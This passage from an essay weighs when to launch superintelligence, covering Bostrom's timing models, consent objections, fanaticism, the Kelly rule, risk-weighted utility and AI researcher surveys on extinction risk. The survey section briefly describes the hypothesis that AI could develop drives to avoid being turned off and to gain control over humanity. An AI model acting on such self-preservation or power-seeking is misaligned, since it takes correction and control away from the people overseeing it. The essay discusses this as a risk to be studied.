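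The case for a short pause is weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. If the death rate fell to its post-success level as soon as the technology existed, the best pause in the same scenario would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Critics have complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. He accepts that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. A developer who thinks today's AI can already speed up medicine should therefore be more willing to wait for the next, more dangerous generation.

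### The old, the ill and the poor

People of different ages would choose different launch dates. Suppose two people care only about how long they live, and one has eight years left while the other has 60. The initial risk is again 50%, and it falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the first person should want an immediate launch, because they would accept any risk up to 54%. The second should want to wait 12.7 years, until the risk falls to 13%.

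The second person can afford to wait for safer technology, but the first will probably die before it arrives. A seriously ill young person is in the same position as the old one. People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance, so they should accept more risk than people who are comfortable. (Jones made a similar point about poorer people and extra consumption.)

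Some philosophers, called prioritarians, think society should give extra weight to benefits for the people who are worst off. The old, the ill and the poor are often among the worst off, and they would gain most from an early launch. Bostrom concludes that prioritarians should favour an earlier date than people who weigh everyone's interests equally.

One reply is that the old have already had their share of life. If living beyond about 70 adds little value, the young have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and society should wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that long lives seem unappealing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI would probably remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients clearly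 valued the time they had left, but we can infer little from this about how much anyone would value their 900th year.

Concern for relatives also affects these preferences. A grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry it for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out among people alive today.

### Self-interest and the impartial planner

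A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, shows how far apart a self-interested decision-maker and an impartial one could be. In Binder's model, a successful superintelligence ends all other dangers and a failed one destroys everything. Waiting makes the system safer but leaves people exposed to background dangers. The decision-maker wants only to maximise the chance of reaching success. They should therefore launch when the risk has fallen to

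background danger ÷ (background danger + rate of safety progress).

For an impartial planner who wants humanity to survive, including future generations, the background danger is the chance of extinction from causes other than superintelligence. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety progress cuts the risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year, the planner should wait until that risk is about 1%.

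For a self-interested person, the background danger is the chance of dying from any cause. For someone with 40 years left, that chance is about 2.5% a year, and the acceptable risk rises to about 19%. A government that feared a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a war would accept about 9%. Both would accept more risk than the impartial planner even if they were no more optimistic about AI, because waiting endangers them more than it endangers humanity.

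The difference can weaken the effect of safety research. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. The impartial planner would keep waiting, but the self-interested person would launch immediately. If that person would otherwise have launched much later, after researchers had made the system far safer, the technique could increase the chance of extinction.

Selfishness alone does not explain the gap between 1% and 19%. A planner who cared equally about everyone now alive, but not about future generations, would reach almost the same answer as the self-interested person, since both would treat deaths from old age as a reason to hurry. Self-interest does not always favour speed, either. A healthy, wealthy company head has more to lose than most people and more time to wait, so the wish for a long life should make them relatively patient. Bostrom notes that profit, glory or influence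 might give some people other reasons to hurry.

### Who agreed to the operation?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and developing superintelligence would be like performing a single operation on more than eight billion patients, many of whom would want it at different times or not at all. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before taking such a risk.

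One could reply that a ban also affects people who have not agreed to it. A dying patient who would gladly accept a 20% risk could lose their only chance of treatment because healthier people voted to wait. This is a serious harm, but it does not give the patient a right to endanger everyone else. A surgical patient accepts a risk only for themselves, whereas nobody could refuse the risk from AI, so the case for asking for consent first is stronger than it is in medicine. Even a majority vote would leave a large minority facing a risk they had rejected.

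Häggström also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He thinks the average person would find it ridiculous to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. The model also leaves out many people's concern for future generations. Häggström would call it paternalism if planners overrode these preferences because they thought people were confused about their own interests.

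Bostrom allows that people may misjudge their interests or say what sounds respectable. In reply to similar criticism, he has argued that voters and governments spend far more on people alive today than on distant generations. Critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. The critics' argument is stronger. A parent may spend almost nothing on people in the 23rd century and still be horrified by a plan that would probably prevent anyone from living then. But Häggström's average person is imaginary, and a dismissive answer to a strange question would not show what risk that person would accept after thinking it over.

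Bostrom's more general defence is that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated and more plausible view, and that philosophers should therefore work out its consequences separately. He acknowledges in his 2026 paper that he leaves the impersonal view for future work, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the first of these limits a "deniability clause" and worries that policymakers will ignore it. Bostrom's surgery comparison makes that more likely, because it is memorable and carries no such warning.

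### Killing most people to save a few

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose someone offered to kill 97% of people today and let the remaining 3% live for another 1,400 years. Average remaining life would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so under the first model the offer is better than doing nothing. Critics say that almost everyone would find the offer monstrous, and that a 97% chance of killing everyone should seem no better.

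Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, and that he never meant it as a level of risk people ought to accept, so his later models include more of the factors that matter. He also sees a possible moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. The lottery would also leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

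This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% risk, but the objection also applies to the later models at lower levels of risk. In the fullest version in the table above, the best plan carries a 21% risk at launch. A plan that was certain to kill 21% of people and give the rest very long lives would also appal most of us. The gamble is worse than that plan in one respect for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, since it might leave nobody to have descendants.

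Even a modest concern for those descendants would delay the launch. The simplest timing model starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. In that model, the best launch date for people alive today is 9.4 years away, when the risk is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait 19.6 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

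## Should a vast payoff be allowed to outweigh a large chance of ruin?

Most of the acceptable risks in the last two sections come from the rule that people should choose whatever has the highest expected utility. The rule works well for small stakes such as parking fines, but mathematicians have known since the 18th century that it leads to stranger choices when the payoffs are enormous.

Their standard example is the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, and doubles the payout for each later toss. The first toss adds £1 to the expected payout (half of £2), the second adds another £1 (a quarter of £4), and so does every later one. The expected payout is therefore infinite, and someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. Yet half of all games pay £2, and only one in 64 pays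 more than £100.

The traditional solution is logarithmic utility, which makes the game worth only £4 to a player with no other wealth. But logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a casino with unlimited funds could bring the paradox back by raising the prizes until the player's utility, rather than their money, doubled with each toss.

### Betting the world at 51 to 49

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put a similar problem to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. Their conversation appears in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying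 everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried's only real condition was that the new Earth be in a separate universe, since otherwise people might have settled it anyway. Cowen asked whether the game would simply lead him into nonexistence. "Well, not necessarily", Bankman-Fried replied, because it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

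Each bet raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets, the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything survives is only 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If anything does survive, there are 1,024 Earths. After 100 bets, the expected number is 7.2 and survival is almost impossible.

Someone who values each Earth equally and maximises expected value will always take one more bet, even though betting forever guarantees destruction. The society in Jones's model avoids this because people value extra consumption less and less as they get richer.

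FTX later failed, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). The fraud alone is not enough to judge whether Cowen's bet was worth taking.

### Reckless or timid

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to consistently refuse to trade a good thing for a small chance of something vast. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. He then offers 100 years at slightly lower odds, and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999.

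Every swap looks excellent. But after 105 swaps the person has a 10% chance of dying that night, and after 693 the chance is 50%. After 50,000, the ticket would give the person a number of years with 50,000 zeros if it worked, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion.

There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The second, which they call timidity, is to refuse at some point and hold that no improvement in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This means denying that "better than" is transitive, which few people are willing to do.

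Many philosophers call the reckless view fanaticism. A fanatic thinks that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than any sure good if the prize is large enough. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism if utility has no upper bound. In the AI gamble, the break-even probability of catastrophe then approaches 100% as the payoff grows.

Fanaticism has costs beyond seeming absurd. A fanatic must think a St Petersburg game with big enough prizes is better than every prize it could pay, so they would trade any winnings for another chance to play. They must also prefer the slightest chance of an infinite good to any finite good for certain. (Bankman-Fried told Cowen that nobody had a good account of infinite utility, and that he thought the problem mattered.)

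Timidity has drawbacks too. The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on utility. Suppose ten billion happy years would take someone almost to the ceiling, and they are offered a coin toss that gives them those years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. If they could raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years by accepting one more second of misery for tails, on this view they should refuse, because the extra years would add almost no utility.

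A ceiling on the total value of the world is odder still. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy beings, the world may be close to the ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would barely matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe, since nothing we do affects those galaxies.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, concludes that fanaticism is the better option. He asks us to choose between a charity that will certainly save a life by handing out mosquito nets and one that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Most people choose the nets, but Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure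 against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt. They may even have to refuse a gamble they know they would accept if they learned more about those events.

Wilkinson's evidence that people misjudge small probabilities weakens the intuition against fanaticism but gives little support to fanaticism itself. His argument about remote events is stronger, though it applies best to the total value of the world. A limit on how much one person can gain from wealth, as in Jones's models, is much easier to believe, because events in another galaxy don't affect how much a person benefits from being richer.

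Another approach is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. One problem is that one can divide any outcome into versions so specific that each falls below the threshold. The approach also would not change the AI gamble for someone who puts catastrophe at 10%, since neither 10% nor 90% is a tiny probability.

Such a person can go ahead without being a fanatic. They are like someone who has accepted 105 of the devil's 50,000 swaps and can consistently refuse the rest. Fanaticism matters more for a developer who thinks catastrophe is almost certain but builds the technology anyway for the small chance of success. Fanaticism can also favour extreme caution. On the impersonal view, extinction could prevent trillions of lives, so a fanatic might make almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk.

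### The Kelly rule

Gamblers have a different answer to Cowen's game. In 1956, John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake on each bet in a long series to make their money grow fastest. If a win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it, the best share is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. With a 60% chance of winning, a gambler should stake 20% of their money each time.

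The table shows what happens to £100 after 100 such bets. The typical result is the median, so half of gamblers do at least that well.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the Kelly rule) | £5,050 | £749 |
| 40% | £220,000 | £78 |
| 100% | £8.3 billion | £0 |

Staking more on a favorable bet always raises the average payoff, but the extra money goes to a few extremely lucky gamblers. Under the Kelly rule, a gambler with a 51% chance of winning an even-money bet would stake only 2% of their money.

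Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a reply to Aaronson. Aaronson had pointed out that campaigners against nuclear power believed they were saving the world, but made it more dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed that too much caution about technology has done great harm, and that technology as a whole is an excellent bet. But he argued that a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good. A society can recover from most failed inventions, but it stakes everything when it builds a technology that could destroy the world.

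The Kelly rule depends on what the gambler wants. Staking the Kelly share maximises expected utility if utility is logarithmic. A gambler who values every pound equally should stake everything every time, and would regard the bottom row of the table as the best. Bankman-Fried valued Earths in this way, so the rule gives him no reason to stop.

The other justification for the rule is that a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes a different share, if the bets go on for long enough. That gives little reason to follow the rule for a bet that people make only once.

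The rule is far too cautious when applied strictly to a single bet. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone following the rule would refuse even a one in a trillion chance of losing everything, whatever the prize. Holding back also carries some risk of extinction, from nuclear war or an asteroid, so both options would be infinitely bad and the rule would give no basis for choosing between them. Jones's society also has logarithmic utility, but it accepts a one in three chance of extinction because Jones gives death a utility of zero rather than minus infinity. The shape of the curve doesn't determine which of these values is right.

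One could also reply to Alexander that AI is a series of smaller bets. Developers can release a modest system, check the results, and stake more if they are good. The Kelly rule recommends this approach, and it makes sense as long as people could survive any possible failure. It stops working with the first system that could kill everyone, because nobody can stake only a fifth of humanity's survival on it.

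Alexander is right that ruin differs from an ordinary loss because it ends all later bets. But people who maximise expected utility can account for this without the Kelly rule, by including the later bets in the value of holding back.

### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

One way to be cautious about a gamble is to give large gains less utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people can also reasonably care about how bad the worst outcome is, even if each additional gain is worth as much to them as the last.

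Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher called Sheila. Every new species gives her the same amount of pleasure. She can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first.

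Choices about money show a similar pattern. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of utilities for the prizes can explain both choices, because in each case taking the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) notes that expected utility could be defended by saying that people are also trying to avoid regret. That would not explain special caution about extinction, since nobody would be left to regret it.

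Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by an adjusted probability of doing at least that well. A risk function, r, makes the adjustment. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

worst outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome).

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might square them instead, so that a 50% chance of something better counts as only 25%.

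Suppose again that successful AI is worth 10, the status quo is worth 6 and catastrophe is worth 0. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, going ahead has an expected utility of 9. For someone who squares probabilities, the 90% chance of success counts as 81%, so going ahead is worth 8.1, which is still more than the 6 from holding back. Squaring lowers the break-even probability of catastrophe from 40% to about 23%.

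A more cautious person would accept less risk. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is just about reasonable, which means treating a 50% chance as one in six. Raising every probability to the power of about 2.6 gives this result, and a person who does so has a break-even probability of 18%.

Risk weighting does not prevent fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. A large enough prize can make up for any adjusted probability of success, however small. If success is worth a hundred times as much as the status quo, someone who squares the probability of success would accept up to a 90% risk of catastrophe, compared with up to 99% for someone who maximizes ordinary expected utility.

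### Choosing for other people

Unlike Sheila, who is risking only her own birthday trip, AI developers are risking other people's lives. Buchak argues that when people choose for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should use the most cautious attitude that is reasonable.

Pettigrew prefers a milder version, in which cautious people count for more but cannot always block a decision. He describes eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They agree on the odds of a fall and on how much they want to reach the summit, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader has no time to ask them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

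Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, agree that many people would want her to turn back, but explain it differently. They think the natural reason is that she should not expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon knows nothing about the patient's attitude to risk. Their explanation is simpler, and it supports Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the public about AI. On either explanation, a developer's own willingness to take risks is a poor reason to take the gamble.

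### When caution favours extinction

In the examples so far, extinction has been the worst outcome. Pettigrew considers a worse one, a billion years in which most people live in constant pain. He assumes this would be as bad as a billion years of great happiness would be good. He gives the happy future a probability of one in 100,000 and the miserable one a probability of one in ten million, and treats a middling future as by far the most likely.

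Under ordinary expected utility theory, the happy future matters far more because it is 100 times as likely. A moderately cautious person who raises probabilities to the power of 1.5 would accept about 35 new birds for certain rather than an even chance of 100. That person would give the happy future a weight of about one in 32 million and the miserable one about one in 6.7 million, so the miserable future would count for nearly five times as much.

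If this person wants to maximise total happiness, they should prefer a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity over one that works to prevent extinction. Pettigrew does not say that anyone should fund the first charity. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with adding up happiness across all possible futures, but takes no side himself.

The argument depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. If it were one in 100 million instead of one in ten million, the happy future would get about twice as much weight as the miserable one, and this person should support preventing extinction. Pettigrew also finds that the conclusion reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. A slightly more cautious person, using a power of 1.6, would still favour extinction if those achievements made the happy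 future eight times as good.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that anyone worried about a miserable future should work to prevent it directly, for example by opposing permanent totalitarianism. However cautious a person is, turning a miserable future into a happy or middling one is better than turning it into extinction, if both reduce the risk of misery equally. Any realistic way of hastening extinction could also make misery more likely. For example, advanced AI might take control away from humanity without killing everyone.

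They have another objection to using future people's attitudes to risk, which is that our choices affect who will exist, and so which attitudes there will be. They imagine someone choosing when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up adventurous. The cautious child's attitude favours having had the later child, and the adventurous child's attitude favours having had the earlier one, so whichever child the parent has, the choice will have been wrong by that child's attitude to risk.

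Mogensen finds a conflict even when the same people will exist whatever happens. Two people can each have a welfare of 5, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The coin toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10. But if both people square probabilities, each values the toss at only 2.75, so both would refuse it. A planner who respects their attitudes to risk must therefore choose the lower total, which Pettigrew's argument does not allow.

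These replies badly weaken the case for extinction, but they do not restore the idea that a cautious person must always put survival first. Someone who fears lasting misery more than extinction could oppose an AI that might enslave people yet worry less about one that might kill them.

### A 10% chance of catastrophe

Suppose someone expects AI to bring utopia, thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and must choose between building it now and never building it. The table shows the highest risk they would accept under each rule. In the first column of figures, success is worth 10 and the status quo is worth 6. In the second, success is worth a hundred times the status quo.

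| Rule | Modest utopia | Vast utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 40% | 99% |
| Risk-weighted, squaring probabilities | 23% | 90% |
| Risk-weighted, at Buchak's limit | 18% | 83% |
| Kelly rule, applied strictly | 0% | 0% |

This person would go ahead under every rule except Kelly's, and adding a small risk of lasting misery would not necessarily change that. Suppose the 10% risk consists of a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a future as bad as the modest utopia is good. Someone who squares probabilities would then value going ahead at 7.9, which is still more than 6.

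A ceiling on utility could change the answer. In Jones's calibration, this person could accept the 10% risk if their risk aversion coefficient is 2, but should refuse it if the coefficient is 3, however large the payoff.

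## What chances do AI researchers give to the best and worst outcomes?

Many AI researchers expect something like utopia from AI and also see roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in October 2023. AI has changed a lot in the three years since, so the results are best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

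AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It found email addresses for about 20,000 people and offered each of them $50 to take part. 2,778 researchers responded, or 15% of those it reached. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

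### Hope and fear in the same answer

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It calls this high-level machine intelligence. The 2,704 who answered divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
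|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, with people flourishing far more than today | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The median chance AI researchers gave to the best outcome was twice the median for the worst, and the mean was about two and a half times the mean for the worst, though news reports concentrated on extinction.

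Most of the researchers (64%) gave some probability to both extremes, so these averages don't simply combine one group expecting an extremely good outcome with another expecting an extremely bad one. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% (about a third of everyone who answered) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

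We cannot use these answers to check whether the most hopeful researchers were also the least afraid, because the five probabilities had to add up to 100%. Someone who gave 95% to the best outcome could give at most 5% to the worst, so hopeful researchers would appear less afraid even if hope had no effect on fear.

A separate question about extinction had no such constraint and allows a rough comparison between groups. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or something similar a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. They also gave extremely good outcomes a higher median, 15% against 10%. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher medians than those who took it in North America, both for extinction (10% against 5%) and for extremely good outcomes (15% against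 10%).

In both comparisons, the group with higher hopes also had greater fears. We would expect this if both come from a belief that AI will be very powerful. But these are group medians, so hope could still be making some individuals less afraid. On the five-part question, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all of these groups.

The answers also don't measure how much risk anyone would accept, and two researchers who gave identical answers could disagree about whether to build the technology. Ignoring the three milder outcomes, the mean probabilities are 23% for something extremely good and 9% for extinction. If success is worth 10, the status quo 6 and catastrophe 0, the expected gain is 0.92 (23% of 4) and the expected loss is 0.54 (9% of 6), so the gamble is worth taking. In Jones's calibration with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, success can never be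 worth more than 7. The expected gain is then at most 0.23 (23% of 1), which is less than the expected loss, so the gamble is a bad one.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts also asked each researcher one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. One was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Another version added the words "within the next 100 years", and its answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The third was how likely the same disaster was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

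These answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but large random groups should hold similar views on average. The same pattern appeared in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

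The question's format also affected the estimates. Researchers gave a mean probability of 16.2% when asked about extinction alone, but only 9% when they divided 100% between five outcomes, even though the five-part question assumed that extremely capable AI would exist.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which some researchers doubt. That is a fair criticism of the five-part question, but not of the extinction questions, which did not include that assumption and had medians at least as high.

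Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem a serious possibility, is harder to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half of the researchers answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. This shows that the survey covered more than extinction, but it doesn't show what researchers would have thought of without prompting.

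Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions encouraged baseless speculation because they did not specify how AI would cause extinction. This vagueness makes the 5% figure harder to interpret. Some researchers wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and Grace accepts that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. The vagueness probably didn't inflate the figure, since the version of the question that named a cause had a higher median.

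### Who answered?

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached did not respond, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Such self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked almost the same extinction question before the event began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. Slightly different wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap between the two surveys, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are probably worried already.

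AI Impacts tried to avoid selection bias by describing the survey's topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who started the survey, 95% finished, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence against bias comes from researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to promote fear of AI, and their median estimate was still 5%.

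Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to respond to the survey because they have fewer emails to deal with. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher. But 59% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% of all respondents who did. Among people with at least 20 years in their field, 48% did.

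Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out conferences on AI ethics. The survey covered people who publish at six technical venues, and others in the field may think differently. AI Impacts did not set out to survey the staff of the leading AI companies either. Respondents who worked in industry gave extremely bad outcomes the same median probability as academics did (5%), and gave extremely good outcomes a slightly higher one (12.75% against 10%).

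Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from organisations that campaign on existential risk. Grace replies that money for this kind of research is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents, which would make little sense if she had wanted a biased sample.

Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the 5% median, though a smaller bias could remain. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions answered none, and Dietterich's refusal suggests that some of them objected to the approach.

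### How well do AI researchers forecast?

Even a perfectly representative survey can only reveal what researchers believe, and their record as forecasters is poor. In 2023 they expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. AI proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, after only three, as Aaronson reported in November 2026. (A mathematician guided part of the work, so the proof does not strictly meet the survey's terms.)

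Their forecasts also depended on the wording. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave a combined forecast of 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities for particular years gave a combined forecast of 34 years away. When AI Impacts asked about automating every job instead of every task, the overall forecast was 2116 instead of 2047, even though jobs consist of tasks.

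Wording can matter even more when probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of the probability of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% figure would mean very little.

Grace doubts that AI researchers would give much lower estimates if they saw the same examples. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would probably write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave slightly higher numbers, but we would expect lower ones if careful thought made the danger seem negligible. These are reasonable replies, but showing AI researchers the examples would be a much better test.

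People with unusually good records of predicting world events have been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, 88 of these "superforecasters" gave a median probability of 0.38% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Both groups were considering a narrower disaster than the AI Impacts survey, which also counted severe disempowerment and mostly set no date. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to an event with no precedent, so it isn't clear which group deserves more trust.

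*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of high-level machine intelligence being bad or extremely bad for humanity. The equivalent mean in the 2023 survey was 27%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

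Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such questions analyze the risk carefully, and he is surely right. Grace's more modest reason for asking them is that the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The surveys are much better evidence of widespread concern than of how large the danger is.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of 20%. That median fell to 10% in the 2022 survey and was still 10% in 2023. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three surveys.

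### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers.

The answers fell into two broad clusters. Experts in the first saw future AI as a tool and tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off if it behaved badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control.

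Field also measured how well the experts knew some basic ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goal is. For example, a system told to make paperclips may try to avoid being turned off, because it can make more paperclips if it keeps running. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

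The experts who knew the least about these ideas were also the least worried. Another of the ideas was scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, reading more would make many researchers more worried. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also partly reflect that people who are already worried about AI are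 more likely to read about its dangers.

Field tested whether a short passage could change experts' minds. Each expert read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, and the small shifts towards concern could have been due to chance. The result gives little support to the idea that researchers are calm only because nobody has explained the problem to them, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect of years of study.

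In the same survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

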